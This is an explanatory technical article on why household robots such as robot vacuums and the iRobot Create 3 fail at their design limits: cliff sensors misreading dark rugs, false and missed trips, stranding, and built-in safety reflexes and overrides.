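# Why consumer robots fail at the edges of their design domain: stairs, slopes and safety stops

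## What a design domain, a safety interlock and a safe state are

Consumer robots are machines that move or balance under their own control in homes, gardens and streets, such as vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers, self-balancing boards, delivery robots and driverless taxis. Their makers design each one for a limited range of conditions, such as level floors, gentle slopes and a charged battery, and add protective functions that stop it when a sensor reading suggests danger. Whether stopping helps depends on where the machine is and whether it can start again.

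A robot vacuum in an empty flat may drive onto a black rug, back off, spin and stop. Some models of the Roomba, iRobot's line of vacuums, then give the message "Drop off detected. Move to a new area, then press Clean," although there is no drop. According to iRobot's help article *Error 6. Roomba® 500*, the cliff sensors that guard the robot against stairs can register a dark surface as an edge. The robot is undamaged and nobody is hurt, but the floor stays dirty until someone comes home. The article gives three other causes for the same error: dirty sensors, an uneven floor, and a robot that really is hanging over the edge of a stair. An owner who reads the message at work therefore cannot tell whether the robot stopped at a staircase or on a rug.

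### The conditions a robot is built for

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the range of conditions it is built for. The term comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. ISO, the international standards body, publishes the same text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, uses J3016's wording to define the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

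That definition does not mention danger. One of J3016's examples is a feature that drives the car in dense motorway traffic and needs the human driver to take over again when the jam clears. Most drivers would say the road has become easier, but the system has reached an ODD exit, the moment when conditions leave the design domain while the system is running. J3016 covers motor vehicles on public roads, so applying its terms to a vacuum or a mower extends them beyond their original scope, though the extension is fairly natural.

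The operational domain is the wider notion: the conditions a machine actually meets in use, whether or not anyone designed for them. J3016's definition of the ODD does not relate the two, and Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, fills the gap with a little set theory. Describe the surroundings by $n$ attributes, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed, and let $D_i$ be the set of values that attribute $i$ can take. The operational domain is then the set of all combinations,

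$$OD = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n.$$

An operational design domain (ODD) specification is a list of statements joined by "and". Shakeri's example restricts a vehicle to motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The ODD consists of every combination of conditions that makes all the statements true, and monitoring it means checking current sensor readings against the list. A car can leave its ODD without changing its own behaviour, for example when a pedestrian walks onto the motorway.

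A specification may leave out some attributes of the robot's surroundings. On the simplest reading, which Shakeri calls permissive, anything left out is allowed, so a vacuum whose manual never mentions floor colour counts as designed for black rugs. iRobot advises owners with dark floors to block off the area with a Virtual Wall, an accessory that keeps the robot out, which in effect removes the rug from the domain.

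The boundary also moves when the machine changes. Shakeri stresses that an ODD belongs to one particular system and shifts with every change to its sensors or design, including its software. In *Robot Vac*, a forum post, the owner of a Wyze vacuum reports that it cleaned black rugs very well at first but began backing away from them after its first update. If that account is right, the update took black rugs out of the robot's domain.

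### From a changed condition to a restart

A robot vacuum and a robotaxi go through much the same chain of events when they stop for a hazard. First, a condition changes, such as the floor ending or the slope steepening. A sensor measures a proxy for that condition, which is a quantity that usually varies with it. When the reading crosses a threshold, it triggers a protective stop, after which the robot may or may not recover.

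The terms for stopping a robot come from machinery safety. An interlock is a device or rule that blocks or stops a machine when a sensor registers a hazard condition. The interlock brings about a protective stop, which ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, defines as an interruption of operation that allows "an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes". The word "orderly" is important, as balancing machines show. Interlocks can also act on starting. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, has a clause on start and restart interlocks, although its scope excludes consumer products.

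Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built an industrial version of the chain. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, moved a one-inch cube between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anything that interrupts its beams, guarded the open side. When a person or the robot broke the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio and the robot came to a balanced standstill. It could not restart until an operator had cleared the opening and acknowledged the stop on a screen. Ding and colleagues divide the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. For a household robot, it helps to split detection into the condition and its proxy, because the sensors are cheap, and to add recovery at the end, because there is no operator.

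The chain can break before any sensor is involved. The designers may not have thought of the condition, or the robot may have no sensor that could measure it. Shakeri mentions vehicles without a smoke detector.

In cheap machines, the proxy is often the problem. The owner of the Wyze vacuum blames the low reflectivity of the black rugs, because the sensor registers a drop when too little light returns. Too much light can apparently cause the same error. *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021), a blog post about a £130 cleaner, describes the machine halting in a patch of sun with a warning about its cliff reading. Pressing a button did not restart it, but a nudge into the shade did. These are single owners' reports, so they show that the fault happens but not how often. Sunlight can affect more expensive sensors too. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on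 assuring the safety of autonomous road vehicles, cites cameras that work poorly in bright, oblique sunlight as a reason to include lighting in the ODD.

A robot can fail even when its sensor reads correctly, if the threshold for reacting is badly set. iRobot's sensors count a drop as a cliff only if it is at least 90 mm, so a 70 mm step down into a sunken living room doesn't qualify, even if the fall damages the robot. The important quantity is the margin between the limit at which the robot reacts and the limit at which it fails. A thin margin may leave the robot no room to stop, while a very wide one makes it stop often for harmless things.

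The stop itself also has to work. Hawkins distinguishes limits on understanding the surroundings from limits on acting in them. Ice is the standard example of the second, because a vehicle can detect it perfectly and still need far more road to stop. Even with perfect sensing, a stop prompted by leaving the ODD happens outside it, in conditions for which the designers have promised the least. J3016 acknowledges that a system may operate temporarily outside its ODD while it carries out its fallback, the response that should end in a safe stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an automated car reaches roadworks outside its domain, a remote operator guides it through, and the radio link degrades halfway. The operator can no longer stop the car properly, and nobody designed the automation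 to stop it there.

The last step is recovery, which may require a sensor reading to return to normal, a button press, a push or a charged battery. The robot can meet only some of these requirements without help.

### False, missed and latched trips

An interlock trips when it stops the machine. A false trip is a protective stop with no hazard present, as on the black rug, and a missed trip is a failure to stop when there is a hazard. With one proxy and one threshold, a designer can trade one error for the other but can hardly eliminate both, because the readings from a dark rug and a stairwell overlap. It is quite reasonable to lean towards false trips, since a vacuum that skips a rug is a nuisance, while one that falls down the stairs may be wrecked and may hit someone. The false trips that owners complain about result from a choice that also keeps the robot off the stairs.

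A latched trip holds until a person resets the machine, whereas a self-clearing trip ends when the reading returns to normal. Factories generally prefer latched trips, and Ding and colleagues built theirs to satisfy the rule against automatic restart in the standards on emergency stops and electrical equipment. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar idea in the automotive literature, where some definitions let a fail-safe system leave its safe state only after an additional measure such as an external reset. Requiring a reset makes sense because a normal sensor reading does not prove that the person has left the cell. But the rule assumes that somebody nearby can look and press the button, and a home robot may trip when nobody is home.

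Stranding is a protective stop that leaves the robot unable to resume or leave without help. Every latched trip strands the robot, if only for the ten seconds it takes someone to walk over. Self-clearing trips can strand it too. The cleaner in the sunlight restarted once its reading changed, but it could not drive out of the sun to change the reading, so it still needed help. The Wyze vacuum was not stranded, because it could back away from each rug and carry on around the edge. The only effect of its false trips was that some rugs went unswept.

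### When a stopped robot is safe

A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without unacceptable risk. ISO's standard for personal care robots defines it as one where the robot presents no "impending hazard", while Stolte and colleagues require that the system pose no "unreasonable risk". The second wording is more useful for robots in public places because it covers a risk that builds up slowly around a machine that is doing nothing.

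Stolte and colleagues also combine safety with usefulness in a single score. For a given combination of faults $f$, the operability $o(f)$ is

- $1$ if the system is in a safe state and provides its function,
- $0$ if it is in a safe state and does not provide its function,
- $-1$ otherwise.

The score was devised for faults, and a black rug is not a fault, but the same idea applies, and the vacuum on the rug scores $0$. The score doesn't measure whether the machine can get from $0$ back to $1$ by itself, which is most of what matters to someone who bought a robot to avoid vacuuming.

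In automated driving, J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its current path or leave the active lanes first. Stolte and colleagues rightly distinguish this condition from a safe state, because the safety mechanism may bring the vehicle to the lowest risk available and that risk may still exceed what anyone would accept. A draft of one automotive safety standard treated the two terms as equivalent.

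The distinction makes no practical difference for the vacuum on a level floor. When it loses power, it stays upright and in place, with nothing bearing down on it. Conventional machinery safety is based on machines that behave this way. Ding and colleagues describe its simplest form, Stop Category 0, as the immediate removal of power, after which the machine comes to a harmless standstill. They call such machines fail-passive.

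Cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it fall because, like a self-balancing board, it depends on active balance, which is stability that needs continuous power and control. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the safe state is therefore a standing robot whose balancing software still works, and no certified method yet covers that part of the chain. A stop command that works when both feet are planted may not work in the middle of a step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats it as uncertain at each moment of a task whether the robot's emergency-stop routine can still bring it to a stable stopping pose without a fall or a forbidden collision.

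A robot that stops driving on a slope must also hold itself in place, with brakes or the resistance of its gears, even when the ground is wet. ISO's standard for personal care robots requires a risk assessment to consider surfaces on which a robot might roll over or slip.

A car stopped in a traffic lane is stable, but the vehicle behind may hit it. Brettin and colleagues summarise earlier work in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this strategy can be unsafe. Stolte and colleagues make the general point that nobody can judge whether a state is safe from the machine alone, because other road users may have to adapt to it.

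### Three failures to keep apart

Hawkins asks a developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can fail to detect the change, or it can detect the change but fail to reach a safe state. A third kind of failure, which these requirements don't cover, can occur after the vehicle has reached a safe state.

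A robot may fail to detect that it has left its design domain because of an error early in the detection process. Its designers may have left a condition unspecified, chosen a misleading proxy or set a threshold in the wrong place. The remedy is to correct the specification, proxy or threshold itself.

A robot may also detect that it has left its design domain but respond badly, like a humanoid that cuts its own power in mid-stride or a car that brakes hard in front of a lorry. Better sensing does not help with this and can make it worse, since a more sensitive detector triggers the bad response more often.

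The robot may instead respond well but be unable to start moving again. The vacuum on the rug is an example, even though its trip was false and it had arguably never left its domain. A better sensor or a gentler stop can't free a robot that has already halted, so it needs a way to resume, such as a reversing routine, a trip that clears itself, or help from a person nearby or connected remotely.

The boundary between a bad response and a stranding depends partly on how long the machine stays stopped. A car that stops in its lane because it cannot safely continue may be doing the right thing for the first minute, but after twenty minutes it may be a hazard to an ambulance. A humanoid that stands balanced while it waits to be reset is safe until its battery runs out.

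## Robot vacuums at stairs and on black carpet

Apart from the few models built to climb stairs, robot vacuums have to stop at the top of a staircase. They detect the drop with cliff sensors, which usually shine infrared light at the floor and measure what comes back. These sensors are cheap and work on most floors, but they are unreliable on very dark ones because black carpet and an open stairwell both return very little light.

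### How an infrared cliff sensor works

Joseph Jones described the basic design in *Robot obstacle detection system*, a patent that iRobot applied for in 2001 and received in 2003 (US 6,594,844). An emitter under the robot sends a narrow infrared beam towards the floor at an angle. A light detector sits about three centimetres away, in a tube that narrows its field of view to a cone, also at an angle. The beam and the cone cross only in a small region, which Jones placed where the floor should be.

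On a level floor, the beam makes a spot inside the detector's field of view, and some of the light reflects into the detector. At the edge of a stair, the beam lands lower down, outside the field of view, so the detector receives little or no light. If any one of the robot's several sensors loses its signal in this way, the control circuit treats it as a drop and turns the robot away. The emitter flickers several thousand times a second, and the circuit responds only to light at that frequency, which should filter out sunlight, lamps and remote controls. The £130 cleaner that stopped in a patch of sun presumably lacked an adequate filter.

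iRobot knew about the difficulty with dark floors. The published application, *Robot obstacle detection system* (2002), describes a simpler version of the sensor whose circuit could not easily tell a distant white surface from a nearby black one. It also lists among the invention's aims a sensor "unaffected by surfaces of different reflectivity". Crossing the beam and the field of view at an angle only partly achieves this. The sensor no longer mistakes a white hall floor at the bottom of a stairwell for floor at the top, however bright it is, because the hall floor lies outside the region where the two cross. But a nearby black carpet can still reflect too little light for the sensor to detect.

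A simplified model shows where the limit lies. Let $\rho$ be the floor's reflectivity and $h$ the distance by which the floor lies below its normal height. According to Jones, the received light is proportional to reflectivity, and the overlap between beam and field of view shrinks almost linearly with height, from full overlap at $h=0$ to none at some depth $H$. Ignoring the further weakening of light with distance, the reading is

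$$S = k\rho\left(1-\frac{h}{H}\right),$$

where $k$ stands for the strength of the emitter and the sensitivity of the detector. If the robot trips whenever $S$ falls below a threshold $T$, it trips at any depth greater than

$$h^{*} = H\left(1-\frac{T}{k\rho}\right).$$

In one of Jones's examples the overlap disappears over 0.45 inches, or about 11 mm. A floor that returns ten times the threshold then causes a trip at a depth of about 10 mm, and one that returns twice the threshold at just under 6 mm. This is a small difference for a large change in brightness, and in that range the sensor does roughly what iRobot wanted. But when a floor returns no more than the threshold, $h^{*}$ is zero and the robot stops on a perfectly level surface. (The 90 mm minimum that iRobot gives for a cliff is far larger than 11 mm, so its products need not share the example's dimensions.)

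A real detector reads something even over a stairwell, because light leaks inside the housing or bounces off a pale stair. The threshold $T$ has to stay above that reading, so engineers can't make the floor's colour nearly irrelevant by lowering $T$ almost to nothing. Jones's rule is to set $T$ so that the sensor still detects "the darkest available floor material", but that depends on which floors the engineers had available, and some customers own darker ones. Carpet pile makes dark floors even harder to detect. In *Robot Vacuums, Thanks For Opto Onboard*, Toal, a marketing manager at the sensor maker Vishay, describes a reflective sensor that reports a count from 0 to 4095. Toal warns that dark shag carpet can "swallow infrared light".

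### False trips and missed trips in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean sensor reads 100 units over a pale floor, 4 over black carpet and 2 over a stair drop, and that the robot stops when the reading falls below 3. The robot correctly crosses both floors and stops at the stairs, but the readings for black carpet and the stair drop are each only one unit from the threshold.

| Sensor | Trips below | Pale floor | Black carpet | Stair drop | Result |
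|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 100 | 4 | 2 | Correct on all three |
| Clean, lower threshold | 1.5 | 100 | 4 | 2 | Missed trip at the stairs |
| Clean, higher threshold | 5 | 100 | 4 | 2 | False trip on the carpet |
| Dust blocks half the light | 3 | 50 | 2 | 1 | False trip on the carpet |
| Dust blocks half the light and scatters 3 units into the detector | 3 | 53 | 5 | 4 | Missed trip at the stairs |

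Light passes through the sensor's cover on the way out and again on the way back, so a film of dust that blocks 30 per cent each way removes about half the light. The robot then avoids a black carpet it used to clean, but the owner notices nothing on the pale floor, where the reading is still far above the threshold.

Dust can also scatter light from the emitter straight into the detector. This is more dangerous because it adds the same amount to every reading, including the one over the stairs. In the last row of the table, the robot cleans the black carpet without stopping and then drives off the top step. An owner who saw only the carpet might think the sensor was working better than before.

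A manufacturer might exclude black carpet from the design domain to gain a wider margin for error. In the example, if the robot only has to handle pale floors, the threshold can be raised to 20. Dust would then have to block four fifths of the light to cause a false trip on the pale floor, and the stairwell reading would have to rise tenfold to cause a missed trip. Including black carpet removes nearly all of that margin.

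### Dark rugs in practice

In 2021 the IBM researcher Dmitry Krotov shared a video of a Roomba driving around inside a rectangular pattern on a rug, unable to leave because it would not cross the dark lines. The Verge covered the video in *Need to trap a Roomba?* (2021). Each safety stop cleared as soon as the robot turned away from a line, but the robot remained trapped because the lines enclosed it.

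Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at iRobot, explained the fault in a reply to the video, which The Verge quoted. The robot shines an LED at the floor, and a photodiode detects the reflected light. If the photodiode receives no light, the robot registers a cliff, and this also happens on very dark carpet. Kehoe said iRobot's newer models no longer had the fault, but "it took YEARS to figure out" how to fix it while keeping the sensor affordable. The cause was therefore mainly the price of the hardware, not machine learning.

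Owners on forums describe milder versions of the same fault, though these anecdotes don't show how common it is. In *Please fix edge detection on vacuum*, a thread on a forum run by the manufacturer Wyze, a robot got stuck trying to follow a white stripe across a dark rug. A second Wyze thread, *Vacuum goes in circles along edge of new rug*, concerns a rug with a dark maroon border about three inches wide. Another owner in that thread had a vacuum that repeatedly circled two dark squares before cleaning the rest of the rug, which made the job take much longer.

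Maroon is a surprising colour in that list, because eufy, another maker of robot vacuums, tells customers that a floor counts as dark only if it is almost pitch-black. The two makers may well use different thresholds. The sensor also responds to infrared, so a rug's visible colour is only a rough guide to the sensor's reading.

Sometimes a change in the robot, rather than the floor, causes the problem. In a repair-site post titled *My Roomba vacuum won't go over dark surfaces, does anyone know why?*, the owner of a 2012 Roomba asks why it has stopped crossing dark kitchen tiles that it cleaned until the week before. A dirty sensor cover or a fading emitter would explain this, but the post doesn't establish the cause. The robot's error signal, six beeps according to the repair guide site iFixit, doesn't either, because each sensor gives only one brightness reading, and a dirty cover and a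 dark floor both lower it.

### Sensors that depend less on colour

A better sensor has to distinguish distance from brightness, and adding a second receiver is one way to do this. In *Proximity Sensing On Mobile Robots*, a patent application from iRobot, Shamlian, Duffley and Romanov (2014) acknowledge that some proximity sensors perform unacceptably on darker surfaces. They propose sensors with either one emitter and two receivers or two emitters and one receiver.

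In their differential version, two receivers at different distances from the floor measure the same spot of light. If the nearer one is at distance $d_1$ and the other is $d_0$ further away, the energies they collect are

$$E_1=\frac{g_1L}{d_1^2}, \qquad E_2=\frac{g_2L}{(d_1+d_0)^2},$$

where $L$ is the light the floor reflects and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gains of the receivers. Dividing one by the other removes $L$, and with it the colour of the floor:

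$$R=\frac{E_1}{E_2}=\frac{g_1}{g_2}\left(1+\frac{d_0}{d_1}\right)^2.$$

If the receivers have equal gains and are 2 cm apart, with the floor 4 cm below the nearer one (again, invented figures), the ratio is 2.25 on both white tiles and black carpet. Over a stair 18 cm deeper, it falls to about 1.19, whatever the colour of the tread. The method still needs some reflected light. If a very dark carpet gives readings of 4 and 2, each uncertain by one unit, the ratio could be anything from 1 to 5, which is too wide a range to tell whether there is a floor.

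Shamlian and colleagues also describe a version with two zones. The near zone covers the space where the floor should be, down to about 3 to 5 cm below the sensor, and the far zone begins at about 4 to 6 cm. The robot keeps driving only if light comes back from the near zone and none from the far zone. A staircase with white risers could fool a single-zone sensor, because light can bounce off a riser and produce a near-zone reading as if a floor were there. The two-zone version also detects light from the far zone, so the robot stops.

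If neither zone returns any light, the robot also stops, because the floor may be too far away or too dark, or the sensor may have failed. Black carpet therefore still causes a false trip. The two-zone design mainly reduces missed trips, which matter more to anyone with stairs. It is unclear from the application which arrangement iRobot used in its products, and Kehoe did not say in his quoted remarks which fix he had in mind.

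Another approach is to measure how long the light takes to return. Texas Instruments' *Obstacle, Cliff Detection and Stuck Prevention All-In-One Reference Design for Robotic Applications* (2019) is a blueprint for such a time-of-flight sensor. Its emitter varies the light at 10 MHz, and the chip measures the delay of the returning wave as a phase shift $\varphi$. The distance is

$$d=\frac{c\,\varphi}{4\pi f},$$

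with $c$ the speed of light and $f$ the frequency. A full cycle corresponds to 15 metres, so a floor 4 cm away shifts the wave by only about one degree and a stair tread 22 cm away by about five. The chip has to measure very small differences, but a black surface and a white one at the same distance should give the same shift.

Texas Instruments tested its time-of-flight design on white, green and black walls, and the errors stayed within about 8 per cent. At a floor distance of 4 cm that is roughly 3 mm, which hardly matters next to the height of a stair. This is good evidence that colour affects this kind of sensor much less than one that judges distance by brightness, though the company was testing a design meant to sell its own chip, and a wall is an easier target than deep pile. The design is meant for surfaces that reflect between 20 and 80 per cent of the light, and by the company's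 own figure black denim reflects only about 10 per cent. Some surfaces are therefore too dark for a time-of-flight sensor as well, although it can handle darker ones than a brightness-based sensor can.

Dirt on the sensor cover also remains a problem. Texas Instruments defines crosstalk as a signal that the detector registers when there is no target, and lists poor cover-glass design as one cause. Image Sensors World (2020) reported on an STMicroelectronics time-of-flight sensor, with uses including vacuum cleaners, that corrects for smudges as they build up on the cover. TDK offers an ultrasonic sensor, which times the echo of a sound and so does not depend on colour.

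### What current models use

Many robots on sale still use reflected infrared. Answering customer questions on Target's product page, *iRobot Roomba 105 Cordless Vacuum*, iRobot's staff explain that this current model has infrared cliff sensors, that the signal doesn't return over a stairwell, and that the sensors need occasional cleaning. They don't mention dark floors, and both the simple and the corrected sensors can use infrared, so it is unclear whether the 105 has the improvement Kehoe mentioned.

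Other makers are blunter. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?*, updated in November 2025, applies to 20 models and describes the problem as common to every robot vacuum on the market with infrared sensors. Kehoe's statement contradicts that, at least for some Roombas. Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* also attributes the problem to the cliff sensors. It exempts no model, and the support site's product list runs up to the Saros Z70.

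Time-of-flight sensors are reaching household robots too. ams OSRAM's *Innovative household robot sensing solutions* describes modules that point at the floor to detect stairs. The chipmaker Infineon has announced a camera module, developed with Roborock, that combines mapping, obstacle avoidance and cliff detection. Both companies sell the parts, and neither account shows how many robots on sale contain them, so a buyer with black carpet has to check the individual model.

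For people who already own an unsuitable robot, eufy recommends setting no-go zones in the app or laying boundary strips on the floor. iRobot similarly recommends its Virtual Wall. These barriers stop the robot from getting stuck on the rug, but the owner then has to vacuum the rug by hand.

### Why robots still fall

Falls appear to be unusual, but none of these makers publishes a measured rate of falls or false trips, and the forum posts aren't enough to estimate one. TP-Link's *Why does My Robot Vacuum Fall Down the Stairs?* states that robot vacuums typically don't fall and that an abnormal cliff sensor may be the cause when one does. The company advises owners to wipe the sensors with a damp cloth and says the robot is unsuitable for black floors.

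A weakening emitter and dust that only blocks light both lower the readings of a simple reflective sensor, so it produces more false trips as it wears. It misses a trip only if the detector receives light that did not come from the floor, such as light scattered by a dirty cover, or if the electronics fail in a way that mimics a floor reading. A robot can also fall after a correct trip if it is moving too fast to stop, or if it reverses over an edge where it has no sensor. The iRobot Create 3 has built-in limits for both situations.

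TP-Link suggests checking the sensors by turning the robot upside down and pressing the start button. With only the ceiling in front of the sensors, the wheels should spin briefly and stop, and an alarm should sound. If the wheels keep turning, the robot would probably drive off a stair.

The check can miss a faulty sensor if a missing signal from any one sensor is enough to stop the robot, as in Jones's design. TP-Link's robot has three cliff sensors, at the left, right and front. If it combines them in that way and the left one wrongly registers a floor, the other two will still stop the wheels and the robot will pass the check. It could then fall if its left side reaches a staircase first. Covering the sensors one at a time would be a better test, and testing with worn or dirty sensor covers would be better still.

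### Tape and foil over the sensors

Some owners respond to false trips by disabling the cliff sensors. According to a reply in the Wyze thread about the striped rug, people tape tin foil over the sensors, and the robot then works on dark carpet. In another forum thread, *Falling into a Black Carpet*, someone with an all-black media room reports reading the same advice online. In *Roomba Mod*, madcorgi opened up a Roomba after buying a Navajo carpet with black areas. These too are anecdotes, but they come from different forums and concern more than one make.

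Foil taped over a cliff sensor stops false trips on black carpet because it reflects the emitter's light straight back into the detector. In an invented example, the sensor might then read 500 on a pale floor, on black carpet and over the stairs. No threshold could tell these apart, so the sensor can no longer detect a real drop.

*Roomba Avoids Black Color Pattern on Rugs*, an Instructables guide by the owner of two Roombas that stopped at black lines, explains how to fool the sensors but warns that the robot will then "run right off the step and fall". It suggests laying a pair of shoes end to end across the top of the stairs, so that the robot bumps into them and turns. This may well work if someone puts the shoes out before every run.

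Once foil covers the cliff sensors, any remaining protection against falls depends on the robot. The backups Shamlian and colleagues describe are switches that detect a wheel dropping and a motion sensor that stops the robot when it tilts too far. Both react only after the robot has started to drop or tip, whereas a cliff sensor is supposed to react before a wheel reaches the edge. On a staircase, the backups may therefore react too late for the robot to back away.

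It is predictable that owners cover the sensors with foil. The false trip happens on every cleaning run, while a fall is unlikely and, in a flat without stairs, may be impossible. Two people in the Wyze thread about the maroon border say they have no stairs and wish they could switch the sensors off. Roborock does not allow this because it considers the sensors essential in most homes. That is a sound reason to have them on by default, but a weaker one for offering no way to turn them off, since owners who use foil instead get a worse solution than any setting Roborock would design. Foil disables the sensor in every room, the app does not show that it is there, and it stays in place when the owner moves to a house with stairs or gives the robot away.

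Robots that map the home could let the owner mark one black rug as floor while keeping the cliff sensors active everywhere else. A robot that has lost its position might ignore its cliff sensors at the top of the stairs, so the marked area would have to be well away from any drop. Even with that risk, this would leave more protection in place than covering the sensors with foil.

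## The iRobot Create 3: built-in limits, and a language model at the controls

Manufacturers rarely describe the safety logic of household robots, so the owners of the vacuums that circled dark rugs had to guess what their machines had sensed. iRobot does publish the rules that stop the Create 3, a robot it built from a Roomba for schools and laboratories, with a cargo bay in place of the vacuum. Users can read its sensors and change its settings through ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source software for robots. The Create 3 later became the base of a robot that language models drove around an office. They sometimes drove it down the stairs.

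### Sensors and reflexes

Four infrared cliff sensors sit under the front of the robot, just behind the bumper. In a sample reading from iRobot Education's *Hazards Detection*, a page of the online manual, each sensor returns a value of about 2,200, and a higher value means a stronger signal from the floor. The sensors apparently respond to brightness, like the ones that misread black carpet as a stairwell. KIPR (2024), which runs the Botball student robot contest, notes in its workshop slides that they can also tell black surfaces from white ones. The manual page gives no threshold, so an owner with a black rug has to test the robot on it.

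Sensor readings set off what iRobot calls reflexes, short automatic movements that take priority over any command from the user. iRobot Education's *Reflexes* describes nine, of which these six matter most at the edge of the robot's domain:

| Reflex | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | A sensor registers a drop | Moves away until the signal clears |
| Wheel drop | One wheel hangs at full extension | Drives the other wheel to get back onto flat ground |
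| Bump | The bumper hits an obstacle | Moves away until the contact ends |
| Proximity slowdown | Infrared sensors in the bumper detect something close | Slows down before a possible impact |
| Stuck | The robot pushes against an obstacle and its wheels lose grip | Tries aggressive manoeuvres |
| Panic | The robot cannot get clear of an obstacle or hazard | Tries more aggressive manoeuvres |

All six reflexes are on by default. In the cliff and bump reflexes, the robot moves until the reading returns to normal and then accepts commands again. The manual doesn't describe the aggressive manoeuvres any further. They probably help a robot wedged under a sofa, but beside a staircase they could move it towards the edge.

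### Reversing only over covered ground

The robot's cliff sensors are all at the front, so it cannot detect a drop behind it. According to iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, the robot may reverse only briefly, and only after it has driven forward. It treats ground it has just crossed without a cliff signal as free of cliffs.

As the robot nears this backup limit, it turns its lights orange, logs a warning and adds `BACKUP_LIMIT` to the list of hazards it publishes. If the user keeps reversing, the robot brakes suddenly and then blocks all backward movement until it has driven forward. The lights turn white as soon as it starts forward, but reversing stays blocked for a little longer, so a program should wait for the entry to disappear from the hazard list before reversing again.

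The rule relies on the robot's memory instead of a sensor, and that memory is no use once somebody has carried the robot to another spot. iRobot calls this kidnapping. The robot detects it by combining several sensor readings, and the backup limit then triggers immediately. The manual's sample message with many hazards may come from such a moment. In it, all four cliff sensors report a drop at the same time, as they would if someone were holding the robot, and another entry is probably the backup limit.

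### Braking distance

After detecting a drop, a robot has to stop before a wheel reaches it. iRobot caps the Create 3's speed at 0.306 m/s while the protections are on. With them fully off, the robot can reach 0.460 m/s, and the manual warns that it may then fail to stop in time at a cliff.

The published figures allow a rough check. From speed $v$, a robot that brakes at a constant rate $a$ travels

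$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The manual gives 0.9 m/s² as both the default and the highest setting for how quickly the wheels follow a speed command. If the robot also brakes at this rate, it needs $0.306^2/1.8$, or about 5.2 cm, to stop from the capped speed and $0.460^2/1.8$, or about 11.8 cm, from full speed, so a 50% increase in speed more than doubles the braking distance.

The robot also keeps moving while its electronics process the sensor reading. A delay of $t$ seconds adds $vt$ to the distance. iRobot does not publish the delay, so the values below are only illustrations.

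| Delay before braking | At 0.306 m/s | At 0.460 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 cm | 11.8 cm |
| 0.1 s | 8.3 cm | 16.4 cm |
| 0.2 s | 11.3 cm | 21.0 cm |

Whether these distances are short enough depends on how far the robot can travel after a sensor crosses the edge before it starts to fall. If that distance is $L$, the longest tolerable delay is

$$t_{\max}=\frac{L}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

For a hypothetical $L$ of 12 cm, the delay can be 0.22 seconds at the capped speed but only about 0.005 seconds at full speed. A robot with those dimensions would be reasonably safe with the cap but have almost no margin without it.

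A heavy load can also use up the margin. iRobot advises users with heavier payloads to lower the acceleration limit. If that limit also governs braking, halving it doubles the braking distance at the capped speed to 10.4 cm, and the tolerable delay in the invented example shrinks to about 0.05 seconds. The manual does not specify whether the cliff reflex has the same limit as an ordinary command. Harder braking would make all these distances shorter, though wheel slip on a polished floor would make them longer.

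### The trap after lifting

The backup limit and the cliff reflex can block each other. iRobot does not describe this case, so the explanation below is derived from the published rules.

If someone picks the robot up and sets it down at the top of a staircase, with its wheels on the landing and its front sensors over the drop, it can't drive forward or backward. Lifting it has blocked reverse until it drives forward, and the cliff reflex blocks driving forward. A black rug in front of the robot has the same effect, without the risk of a fall, if it is dark enough for the sensors to detect it as a drop.

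The reflex has the same problem, because it is supposed to move the robot away from the drop and the direct way is backwards. iRobot doesn't say whether a reflex may reverse the robot when a user may not. If it may, the robot backs over ground that no sensor has checked. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is until the panic reflex starts, and it is just as unclear whether that reflex may reverse.

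The only move left is to turn on the spot. With its two wheels running at equal speed in opposite directions, the robot rotates without moving forward or back, so neither rule forbids it outright. Once the sensors are over ordinary floor, the robot can drive off, and after a short distance it can reverse again.

This way out has limits. A round body turns within its own footprint, but a load that sticks out may hit a wall or a banister. Each wheel also follows a circle whose radius is half the distance between the wheels. During a half turn, one wheel passes through the point nearest the stairs, and it drops over the edge if the edge is closer to the axle than that radius. The robot also needs a direction in which its sensors detect floor. In the middle of a large, very dark rug there is none, so the robot is stranded until somebody moves it.

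The kidnap rule is still reasonable. If the person had set the robot down with its back to the stairs, the rule would have kept it from reversing over them, and the robot could have driven forward straight away. The robot has trouble only when it faces the hazard, and a program can help in that case. The robot publishes the cliff signals, the `BACKUP_LIMIT` entry and the kidnap status in its messages, so a few lines of code could recognise the combination and try a turn.

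### Switching the protections off

The `safety_override` setting controls the speed cap and the backup limit. Its default value is `none`. Setting it to `backup_only` removes the backup limit but keeps the speed cap, and `full` removes both. Users can also disable the reflexes, individually or all at once.

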